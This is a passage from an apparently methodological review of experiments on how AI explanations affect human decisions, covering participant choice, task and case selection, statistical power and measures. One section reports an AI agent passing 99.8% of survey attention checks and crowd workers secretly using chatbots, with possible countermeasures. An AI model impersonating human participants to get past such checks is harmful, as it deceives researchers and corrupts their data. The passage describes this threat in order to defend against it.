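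Gaube and colleagues varied the explanation. Their physicians read chest X-rays with a written diagnosis, and on some X-rays arrows pointed to the area that supported it. With the arrows, internal medicine and emergency physicians were 5.7 percentage points more accurate (p = 0.042), and radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate (p = 0.12). The paper's title says that non-experts benefit, and many readers will infer that experts do not.

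The results do not support that inference, because one p-value below 0.05 and another above it do not show that two effects differ. The paper's regression models do not test the difference, but the published figures imply rough standard errors of 2.8 and 2.2 points for the two gains. The gains differ by 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. If both groups benefited equally, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already close to 90% correct without arrows.

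Later papers can make the contrast sound stronger than it was. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), an experiment with professionals who score sleep recordings, cites Gaube's work as showing that clinicians with less experience benefited most. Gaube's groups differed in specialty, and the non-radiologists had practiced slightly longer on average (10.8 years versus 9.5).

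All the advice in Gaube's experiment was correct, and the team counted a physician's answer as accurate if it agreed with the advice. The arrows may have helped physicians see the disease, or may only have made the advice more persuasive. An experiment would need to include some wrong advice to distinguish between these explanations.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) included wrong advice and had far more participants. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

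The table shows how lay people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they got help from the AI.

| What lay people saw | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation did best overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when the AI was wrong. It made people more likely to follow the AI in either case.

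In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. The plain prediction helped these physicians most. Xu and colleagues conclude that lay people accepted the AI's errors, while experienced physicians resisted them. In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

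That goes further than a comparison of these two experiments allows. The physicians and lay people did different tasks with different AI models, and Xu and colleagues say the two experiments are not directly comparable. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Unaided, lay people were right about 70% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a lot. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Unless their first diagnoses were much more accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, they could not have lost the 21 points that lay people lost. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may therefore be a floor effect, because their scores had little room to fall.

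Researchers can compare levels of training fairly only if both groups do the same task, so Xu and colleagues also recruited 320 medical students to do the physicians' task.

Another approach is to measure knowledge within a single sample. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants to say for each problem whether they knew the answer, might work it out, or could not solve it. On problems they could not solve, participants did much better when they saw the AI's reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments for and against its answer than when they saw only the answer. Explanations therefore helped people most where they knew least, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations mainly mislead the uninformed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, prior knowledge of a claim did not reliably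 change how often participants agreed with the AI. But participants reported full knowledge of only 2.5% of the claims, so the study could show little about the effect of expertise.

Asking participants how familiar they are with each case takes little effort and would be worth doing in most experiments. The answers still need careful interpretation, because the problems people cannot solve are also likely to be harder in other ways.

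### An experiment on intended users, and its cost

Kayser and colleagues recruited people close to the intended users of an AI system for chest X-rays. They wanted doctors and medical students who could read an X-ray but were not specialist radiologists, because such people know enough to question the AI and still have reason to consult it. They recruited through mailing lists and professional networks, mainly in Britain and Romania. Of the 223 people who filled in a screening form, which included a quiz on three X-rays, 85 took part.

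Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's finding alone, 20 with the finding and a heat map, 20 with the finding and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. The AI was right in 70% of cases. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained, so the team could separate wrong recommendations from wrong explanations.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, participants with a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The clearest harm relative to the AI-only condition occurred when the AI was wrong but the text contained a lot of correct detail, which made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI. Some of the paper's effects lost significance after a correction for the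 number of tests. Despite the harm, 78% of participants ranked the system with written explanations first or second of the four. Participants also judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate.

These results, along with other work, give reason to doubt that medical training protects people from persuasive text. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews evidence that nearly all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who assess skin conditions and were not warned that some of the model's answers were wrong. As the title indicates, these physicians also relied on the model when they should not have.

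Using clinicians limited Kayser and colleagues to a small sample of 85 people. If they had divided them into four separate groups, each would have had about 21, and an effect would have needed a *g* of about 0.86 or more to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. That is more than nine times the average gain from explanations in Haag's meta-analysis. Instead, everyone worked under all four conditions, and a simulation based on four pilot studies suggested that 80 people would then be enough.

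This design produced 6,800 judgements, but from only 85 volunteers. More judgements per person give a better estimate of how those 85 behave, but do much less to show how other doctors would. When a paper leads with the number of answers, readers therefore also need the number of people. For example, the abstract of *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, gives the size of an experiment with radiologists as 2,020 assessments.

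### Do crowd workers respond differently?

In their automated meta-analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers gained less from AI help than other participants did (p < 0.001). Results from crowd workers may therefore not generalise to professionals. But like the finding on explanations from the same analysis, this one comes from comparing different experiments, so it does not show that being a crowd worker reduces the gain. Crowd experiments may involve shorter tasks, weaker incentives or problems that people can solve unaided, and any of these could reduce the gain.

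The finding also does not show whether crowd workers gain less from explanations in particular. To test this, researchers would have to give crowd workers and professionals the same cases and randomly assign people within each group to see explanations or not. This would show whether a result from one group holds for the other, which is usually what a reader needs to know. It would not show why the groups differed, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a profession.

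There is another possible reason for the smaller gain. Some crowd workers in the "unaided" groups may have been using AI already.

### Inattention and answers written by AI

Careless participants usually make an effect look smaller. If one participant in five answers at random in every condition, a true gain of 3 points will appear as 2.4. Participants who accept every recommendation without reading the explanation dilute its effect in the same way. An experiment with many such participants can show no benefit from an explanation that works well for people who read it.

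Researchers often remove inattentive participants. Nourani and colleagues dropped 5 of their 116 participants because of data errors or because their written comments suggested inattention. This is reasonable in small numbers, but removing people after they have seen different conditions can introduce bias. If careless participants get bored by long explanations and fail a check, the people left in the explanation group will be more careful than those in the AI-only group. It is safer to put attention checks before random assignment and keep everyone who passes.

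AI-written answers are a harder problem because they can look careful. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. In a follow-up the same year, they and several colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers did so when given no instructions about using one. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half. These figures come from writing tasks, where a model saves the most effort, so they may be too high for tasks that need only a click. They also date from 2023, and models have since become far better and more widely used.

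Fully automated participants are now possible too. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. These checks may still catch inattentive people, but passing them is no longer evidence that a participant is human.

Explanation experiments are easy to automate. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) openly used AI models in place of human participants. A short prompt told a model to pretend to be in a user study, gave it five labeled Census records, and asked it to classify a new one. A crowd worker could use a chatbot the same way for the Census half of the model case. The unaided group would then have AI help, and the explanation group's results would partly measure how a chatbot reacts to explanations. Openly simulated participants may be useful for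 trying out materials, but they cannot settle how people respond. The paper cautions that its accuracy plots do not establish that the models replicated human comparisons that were not significant.

Each countermeasure has a weakness. Blocking copy and paste does not stop someone from photographing the screen. Logs of typing and mouse movement can expose pasted text, but a capable AI agent might imitate human input. Bonuses for accuracy, such as the double pay that Kayser and colleagues offered the top 20%, encourage effort but also reward anyone who secretly consults a better model. Screening quizzes are less informative than they used to be because participants can consult a model for those too. The strongest check is to watch some participants do the task, in a laboratory or on a video call, and compare their results with the online sample's. If the two differ a lot, the online data are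 suspect. Free-text answers need particular caution. Those that Ehsan and colleagues collected were valuable evidence of how people interpreted the robots, but a team repeating that study online today could not assume that people had written the answers.

### When a convenience sample is good enough

Convenience samples are still useful for testing claims about a general mechanism, such as whether fluent text makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Any group that can do the task is a fair place to start, and a large crowd sample can detect effects that a study of 85 doctors would miss. Evidence from other groups can then show how general the mechanism is. Lay people in Xu's experiment and clinicians in Kayser's both did worse with written explanations than with heat maps when the AI was wrong. Neither experiment alone would be strong evidence of a general tendency, but together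 they make one fairly plausible.

Lay people are also sometimes the intended users. Someone worried about a mole may photograph it and ask an AI system, and studying dermatologists would reveal little about how that person responds to the system's answer. Ehsan and colleagues chose Mechanical Turk workers partly because these workers resemble ordinary consumers of AI more closely than students do.

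Experts also vary too much to be treated as a single group when comparing them with lay people. The primary care physicians in Xu's experiment had between 1 and 25 years of experience. In Gaube's experiment, the arrows helped radiologists little on most cases but seemed to help them considerably on the hardest one. A result from one group of clinicians may therefore not hold for another. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that every study report its participants' knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis. This would let readers judge how closely the participants resemble the people they have in mind, though it would not make the sample more representative.

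Convenience samples are least useful for showing that an explanation does not help experts. If the explanation works by letting knowledgeable people spot a bad reason, people without that knowledge will show no benefit, however many take part.

### A worked choice for a medical study

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read chest X-rays at night, when no radiologist is on duty. The hospital wants to know whether written explanations would help emergency doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

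In an experiment on AI explanations of X-rays for emergency doctors, most crowd workers could not tell whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, so their responses would mainly measure how persuasive the text is. Psychology students have the same limitation. Medical students are much better, but they have less practice than the doctors and have never been responsible for a night shift. Emergency doctors are the right participants, which is why it would be a waste to use them on an untested design.

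Recruiting in stages makes better use of each group of participants. The team could begin with up to 200 crowd workers, who would try out the instructions and screens and report anything confusing. At $4 each, which is what Alufaisan and colleagues paid, this would cost at most $800 before platform fees. The team should not use this stage to pick the explanation that raises accuracy most, because in Xu's experiments lay people did best with written explanations, while physicians did best with the prediction alone.

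Medical students could then try the real X-rays. The team could use their results to identify cases that are too easy or too hard and to decide how many doctors it needs. This step might have reduced the problem Gaube and colleagues had with radiologists who were nearly always right.

The main experiment would use about 80 emergency doctors. Paying them at Kayser's rate would cost roughly $3,000, so recruiting them is the harder task. About 210 people would have to fill in the screening form if the same share went on to take part as in Kayser's study. With so few participants, the team should test only two conditions, the AI's finding alone and the finding with a written explanation. Each doctor could then judge 40 X-rays in each condition instead of 20. If the AI is wrong on 30% of the X-rays, each condition would have 960 judgements of wrong advice, which matter most to this hospital, compared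 with 510 in Kayser's experiment.

It would also help to give the final set of X-rays to a new group of medical students. If explanations affect students and doctors by similar amounts, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large difference, the team has some reason to use students in its next study of the same system. If the effects clearly differ, the team will need doctors again.

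If the hospital wanted to offer the system to patients instead, crowd workers would be a reasonable main sample, provided the team also recruited older and sicker people. The doctors' results would be a poor guide to how patients would respond.

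## Choosing the decision task, the test cases and the AI system

After recruiting its emergency doctors, the hospital still has to decide which X-rays to show them and how often the AI should be wrong. These choices can change a result as much as the choice of participants. Most experiments use one task, a few dozen cases and one AI system, but researchers often use them to draw conclusions about explanations in general.

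### The same explanations on two tasks

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran the same comparison on two tasks. They asked 782 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. On each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. One group on each task saw no explanation. Each of the other groups saw one type: how much each input mattered to the model overall, how much each input contributed to that prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual.

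Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. When people predicted reoffending, showing each input's contribution met more of these goals than the other explanations did. When they predicted forest cover, many of the explanations met none of them. In a longer journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Wang and Yin found that showing contributions still worked comparatively well on the familiar task when the AI model was more complex.

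People's opinions of explanations also vary with the task. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. No style was rated best across scenarios and people.

Wang and Yin attribute their result to how much people know about the subject. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in many other ways, as the Census and COMPAS tasks did, and any of these differences could explain the result. One way to narrow down the explanation is to change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same.

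### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes as the decision task in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people from Prolific had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

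The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") worked less well than the path and no better than no explanation. When the team used blue for the part of the path beyond the wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

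Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a weighing of costs and benefits. A person can follow the AI, which takes no effort but sometimes gives a wrong answer, or can make the effort to find out whether it is right. A simplified version of their account shows when an explanation should help. Let *B* be what a right answer is worth to the person and *q* the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI is right. Someone who follows the AI blindly loses *B* whenever it is wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than

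(1 − *q*) × *B*.

Without an explanation, a person can check the AI's answer only by solving the case, which takes effort *s*. With an explanation, checking takes effort *k*. If *s* and *k* are both below (1 − *q*) × *B*, people catch the error with or without the explanation, and if both are above it, they follow the AI either way. An explanation reduces overreliance only when (1 − *q*) × *B* is above *k* but below *s*, so that checking with the explanation is worth the effort but solving the case is not.

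The bonus study gives a rough idea of how much checking is worth. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the bonus is 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents, which pays for 30 seconds of a participant's time at the usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes. That may be enough time to trace a highlighted path but is probably too little to solve a 50-by-50 maze. With a bonus of 1 cent, checking is worth about half a second. Money cannot be the only benefit of checking, because most of the studies paid no bonus and some participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

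If the account is right, many experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of judging the calories in a photo of a meal, where checking the AI's estimate for each ingredient is about as much work as estimating the total. The anchors in the model case may have had the same problem. Participants could read a defendant's short description about as quickly as the rule, and they could not tell from the rule whether the prediction was right.

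The benefit in hard mazes appeared again with new participants in the bonus study, and the team compared written and highlighted explanations directly. The claim that the benefit depends on difficulty has weaker support. On the scale of the team's statistical model, the path reduced overreliance by 0.2 in easy mazes, 0.9 in medium ones and 1.7 in hard ones. Based on the published intervals, the gap between easy and hard mazes has a standard error of about 1.1, so a gap at least this large would arise about one time in seven if difficulty didn't change the benefit.

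### Testing the account on other tasks

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations helped less on harder tasks, the opposite of what one might conclude from the mazes. Its 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as physician or surgeon. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer.

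The team measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8.

Difficulty is 0 when everyone chooses the same answer, 0.5 when 60% do, and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039) and may have reversed on the hardest biographies.

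The two experiments are compatible because "hard" means something different in each. A hard maze takes longer to solve, but anyone can find its one right answer with patience, and a viewer can see that a path through a wall is wrong without knowing the true exit. A biography is hard because more than one profession seems plausible, and it takes no longer to read than an easy one. Highlighting a word like "patients" shows what influenced the AI, but it does not help a reader who cannot tell whether the person is a physician or a surgeon. In the account's terms, highlighting words hardly reduces the effort of checking the AI's answer, whereas highlighting the path does reduce it.

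This also helps explain a result from the section on participants that seems to contradict the title of Zhang's paper. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people benefited most from seeing the AI's reasoning on problems they could not solve, possibly because people can often follow steps they could not have come up with.

The account risks becoming too easy to defend, because if an explanation fails, someone can always say that it must have been too hard to check. To test the account properly, researchers need to measure effort before they look at overreliance, for example by timing pilot participants as they solve cases alone and as they check answers with the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly addressed this in their last study, which let people choose between the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits and the suggestion with an explanation for fewer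 credits. People would give up about 17 more credits for an explanation in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written moves.

The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is also fairly weak. The effect of highlights on accuracy did not change significantly with difficulty (p = 0.118). When the team divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups, accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without highlights in any group.

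Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, measured need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking. People who enjoy thinking should find it less of a burden to check the AI, and so overrely on it less. They used data from two of their own earlier experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job applications. They compared feature attributions with what they call model-centric explanations, which were anchor rules for the loans and descriptions of the model's general behaviour for the jobs.

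When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, people low in need for cognition accepted its answer 28% of the time with a model-centric explanation and 11% with a feature attribution. For people high in the trait, the rate rose from 17% to about 24% (p = 0.041 for the difference between the groups). An explanation that only made checking easier could not raise overreliance, but an explanation can also make the AI look more reliable. If it raises *q* from 80% to 90%, the value of checking falls by half, and some people who would have checked no longer do. This would also explain why the written explanations in Xu's and Kayser's experiments led people to accept more wrong advice.

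That addition to the account seems necessary, but Cau and Spano's result is too fragile to justify it. The result comes from 133 decisions, and the paper's percentages do not match its regression, which implies rates of about 62% to 81% for the job applications. Need for cognition made no clear difference in the hard mazes either. In Cau and Spano's first report on the loan data, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people high and low in the trait did not differ significantly in accuracy.

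Cau and Spano present their use of two tasks as strengthening external validity, but they pooled the decisions from both and did not report whether the explanations worked differently on loans and jobs, which readers need to know to judge that claim. Their reanalysis has no AI-only condition, so it cannot show that either kind of explanation is better than none. They report that feature attributions made people more accurate, but only on cases where the AI was right, and in those cases anything that makes people follow the AI more will raise accuracy. Their original analysis of the loan experiment, which also covered wrong advice, found that counterfactuals improved accuracy but feature attributions did not.

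The cost-benefit account is still the best candidate for explaining why results conflict. It fits both the maze and the biography results, and researchers can use it to decide what to measure in advance. But so far, one team has run all the direct tests, using one artificial task.

### Why 20 cases are a small sample

All of Zhang's evidence about overreliance comes from 14 biographies. The study had 200 participants, but a claim about how explanations affect decisions covers cases as well as people, and 14 is a small sample of cases.

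The choice of test cases matters because an explanation's effect differs from case to case. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tested three kinds of explanation on 501 people who had to decide which mushrooms were safe to pick. The effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations seemed to work best when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one. A researcher who chose more mushrooms whose explanations did this would have found a larger benefit.

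A statistical model can include this variation. Let *x* be 1 for participants who see explanations and 0 for those in the AI-only condition. The score of participant *i* on case *j* is then

score = *b* + *p*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + (*β* + *s*ⱼ) × *x* + *e*.

Here *b* is the average score without explanations, *p*ᵢ is how much better than average the participant is, and *c*ⱼ is how much easier than average the case is. The researcher wants to know *β*, the average effect of explanations over all cases of this kind. The term *s*ⱼ is how much the effect on this case differs from that average, and *e* is chance variation in a single answer. Statisticians call participants and cases crossed random factors, because every participant judges every case and both are samples from larger populations.

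With *n* participants in each group and *m* cases, the standard error of the estimated effect is the square root of

*σ*ₛ²/*m* + 2*σ*ₚ²/*n* + 2*σ*ₑ²/(*n* × *m*),

where each *σ* is the standard deviation of the matching term in the model. How easy the cases are drops out, because both groups judge the same ones. The number of participants appears only in the last two terms. Even with unlimited participants, *σ*ₛ²/*m* remains.

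Suppose everyone judges the same 20 cases. The standard deviation is 6 percentage points for true accuracy across people, 45 for chance variation in a single right-or-wrong answer, and 15 for the explanation's effect across cases. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Participants per group | Ignoring variation between cases | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
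| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

Recruiting twenty times as many participants reduces the true standard error only from 4.1 to 3.4, but an analyst who ignored the variation between cases would calculate it as 0.5. A gain of 3 points would then look like overwhelming evidence, although it could easily be due to which 20 cases the researcher picked. The experiment would need about 200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of 3 points, however many people took part.

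Using more cases can reduce the standard error even if each participant judges the same number. If 50 people per group each judged 20 cases drawn at random from a pool of 80, the standard error would be about 3.0 points, assuming that the cases' difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points. If everyone judged the same 20 cases, adding participants could not bring the standard error that low.

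The 15-point figure is invented, and the limit depends heavily on it. If effects varied between cases by only 5 points, the limit for 20 cases would be 1.1 points instead of 3.4, which is small enough for many purposes. Anyone with pilot data can estimate how much effects vary between cases.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) described this problem in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*. They showed that analyses that ignore variation between the materials can be badly biased, and recommended models with crossed random factors for participants and materials. The models used by Zhang's team and by Cau and Spano include random effects for participants but not for cases. In Zhang's study, each of the 14 biographies has only one difficulty level, and the highlights may have worked better on some biographies for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Zhang's p-value of 0.039 is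 therefore probably too small.

Hand-picked cases are still not a random sample when the statistical model treats them as a random factor. Zhang's team began with 30 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly, then dropped 11 because volunteers working without the AI had mostly made the same mistake. Dropping them was sensible, since a person who would have made the mistake anyway is not relying on the AI. But it removed the errors that people are most likely to make themselves, which may be the hardest to catch in practice. The result applies at most to other cases chosen in the same way.

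A study that measures overreliance has even fewer usable cases, because only those with wrong advice count. Each participant saw wrong advice on three of the hard mazes, five of Zhang's biographies or four of Cau and Spano's loan applications. Xu's lay participants saw it on two skin images, and Kayser's doctors saw it on 24 X-rays, an unusually high number. Researchers have good reasons to keep sessions short, but they can still give different participants different cases. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (2023) drew on 300 defendants for an experiment on reoffending.

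### The AI system as part of the treatment

People in these experiments respond to the AI system as well as to its explanations, so changing the system, for example to a less accurate one, can change the result. In Xu's melanoma experiment, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 2.9 points compared with the prediction alone, because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. If the AI had been right on only six and people had responded in the same way, the explanations would have lowered their accuracy by 0.9 points.

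Few researchers vary the AI's accuracy. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed user studies of saliency maps, also called heat maps. About 79% of the studies varied the explanation method, but only 13% varied accuracy.

Many experiments also show people more errors than the real system would make, because researchers need errors to measure overreliance. Cau and Spano's loan model was right on 83% of its test cases but wrong on half of the cases participants saw. Zhang's model was right 89% of the time in testing and 74% of the time in the experiment. If a paper gives separate results for right and wrong advice, a reader can weight them by the system's real accuracy. This only partly corrects the problem, because someone who sees the AI fail on every second case may become more suspicious than someone who sees it fail on every tenth.

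Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) point out that testing an AI on cases like its training data may overestimate its real accuracy. In their example, a model trained on defendants aged 25 or over may do worse on younger ones.

Other researchers simulate the AI, usually to have more control over the experiment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance, found that about a third did this. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) used only handmade materials so that the researchers could vary exactly how well each explanation matched the image. A simulation also lets researchers decide which cases the AI gets wrong.

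The drawback is that the researchers also decide what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong, which can determine the result. The paths through walls in the mazes were bound to expose errors, while the hand-drawn heat maps in Nourani's insect experiment were bound to hide them from novices. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems do not provide such ideal explanations. Their experiments show that people will use an explanation that exposes mistakes, but cannot show how often real explanations do so.

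Real systems can also give the right answer with a wrong explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied this by asking 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The language model GPT-4o supplied the advice and explanations, and the team made sure the advice was always right. For one group, they had the model write explanations that cited features of the wrong style.

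| Group (40 people each) | With AI help | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While using the AI, people given wrong explanations were less accurate than people given correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly less accurate than people given advice alone (p = 0.29). The experiment therefore does not show that a wrong explanation is worse than none. In their abstract, Spitzer and colleagues also report that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task on their own. People who had seen wrong explanations did score lower afterwards than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The evidence that wrong explanations affected understanding is stronger. When participants described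 the three styles in their own words, those who had seen wrong explanations scored lower than those who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046).

As in Gaube's X-ray experiment, the advice was always right, so the accuracy scores don't show whether people understood the advice or just followed it. In practice, a wrong explanation might be useful if it alerts people to faulty reasoning by the AI, but here doubting the advice could only lower a person's score. Still, the 6.5-point gap between correct and wrong explanations is larger than most effects in this literature. Researchers who test a language model's explanations without checking their content average the effects of good and bad explanations in unknown proportions.

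### Older classifiers and language models

Wang and Yin, Zhang's team and Alufaisan's team all studied explanations of conventional classifiers' predictions. A language model's explanation, by contrast, is fluent prose that can include facts that were not on the screen and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. These results fit the extended cost-benefit account well, because an ordinary explanation makes the model seem more reliable, while a source or a visible contradiction makes a mistake easier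 to find.

The increase in reliance on wrong answers agrees with Marusich's results for neutral explanations from GPT-4o. But these experiments also used different tasks from the older ones, so they do not show that language models have changed how people respond to explanations. Experiments that vary only the explanation, and not the AI's prediction, are more informative. In Xu's study, text from a language model affected lay people more than a heat map did, whether the AI was right or wrong. The form of the explanation therefore seems to matter in its own right, and results for highlights or rules do not reliably predict how strongly people will respond to prose.

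Specific figures go out of date quickly because people are usually working with a better model by the time anyone reads the paper. Spitzer and colleagues collected their data in August 2024 with a version of GPT-4o from that May, and their paper came out in November 2025. Zhang's experiment took 15 months to be published.

How much an explanation can help depends partly on how good the AI is. Suppose an explanation halves the share of wrong advice that people accept, from 60% to 30%, without affecting how they treat right advice. If the AI is right on 80% of cases, people's accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. If it is right on 98%, their accuracy rises by only 0.6 points, which few experiments could detect. But people also give better models harder tasks, and an explanation that is easy to check could be more useful when solving the problem alone takes a lot of effort. Everyday experience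 with AI may also change how reliable people expect it to be, and so how often they check it.

An old experiment can still be useful if it tested something that has not changed. The finding that people catch more errors when the errors are easy to see probably holds for any AI system. But if anchor explanations failed to raise accuracy with a 2020 classifier, that is weak evidence about a current language model.

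### A checklist for tasks, cases and systems

These steps use the hospital's X-ray experiment as an example.

1. Describe the real decisions that the claim is about, then list how the experimental task differs from them. If most X-rays taken at night are normal, a set in which half show pneumonia is a different task.
2. Time a few pilot participants as they solve cases alone and as they check the AI's answer with the explanation. If the times are similar, the cost-benefit account predicts little benefit, and finding none would reveal little about explanations on other tasks.
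3. Draw cases at random from a defined pool, such as every chest X-ray taken at night last year. If the AI's errors are rare, sample right and wrong cases separately. Report every case dropped and the reason.
4. Use many cases and give each participant a random selection. The main expense for the hospital would be getting a reliable diagnosis for each X-ray, so it should budget for radiologists' time as well as for participants. Include cases as a random factor in the analysis, and let the effect of the explanation vary between them.
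5. Count the different cases with wrong advice. If there are only five, the experiment can show little about overreliance in general, however many doctors take part.
6. Use the real system's predictions and explanations where possible, and have experts rate the explanations without seeing participants' answers. In a simulation, state what the explanations look like when the AI is wrong.
7. Report the model's version, the date, and its accuracy both in the experiment and in normal use. Give results separately for right and wrong advice.
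8. Before making a general claim, add a second task that differs in a way the theory says should matter, and test whether the effect differs between the two. A second task can refute a general claim, but it takes many more to support one.

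## Choosing the procedure and the measures

After choosing participants, cases and an AI system, researchers must decide what to ask people to do and what to record. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals but led to nearly opposite conclusions about which explanation people preferred.

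### Predicting the AI or making the decision

A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Explanations of its answers either showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar (example-based) or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who saw explanations got one kind for 12 meals and the other kind for the remaining 12.

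In the first experiment, 183 Mechanical Turk workers did a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the decision researchers care about. They saw the true fat content and used the explanation to predict the AI's answer. This is forward simulation, which the first section described as a measure of understanding. In the second experiment, 102 other workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked unaided, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw the answer with an explanation.

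| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Real decision: examples | Real decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made an error | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that people like and trust examples more, and that both explanations convey the AI's behaviour equally well. When people made real decisions, they liked and trusted the ingredient lists more, but caught more of the AI's errors with examples (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either explanation (78% with examples and 81% with lists).

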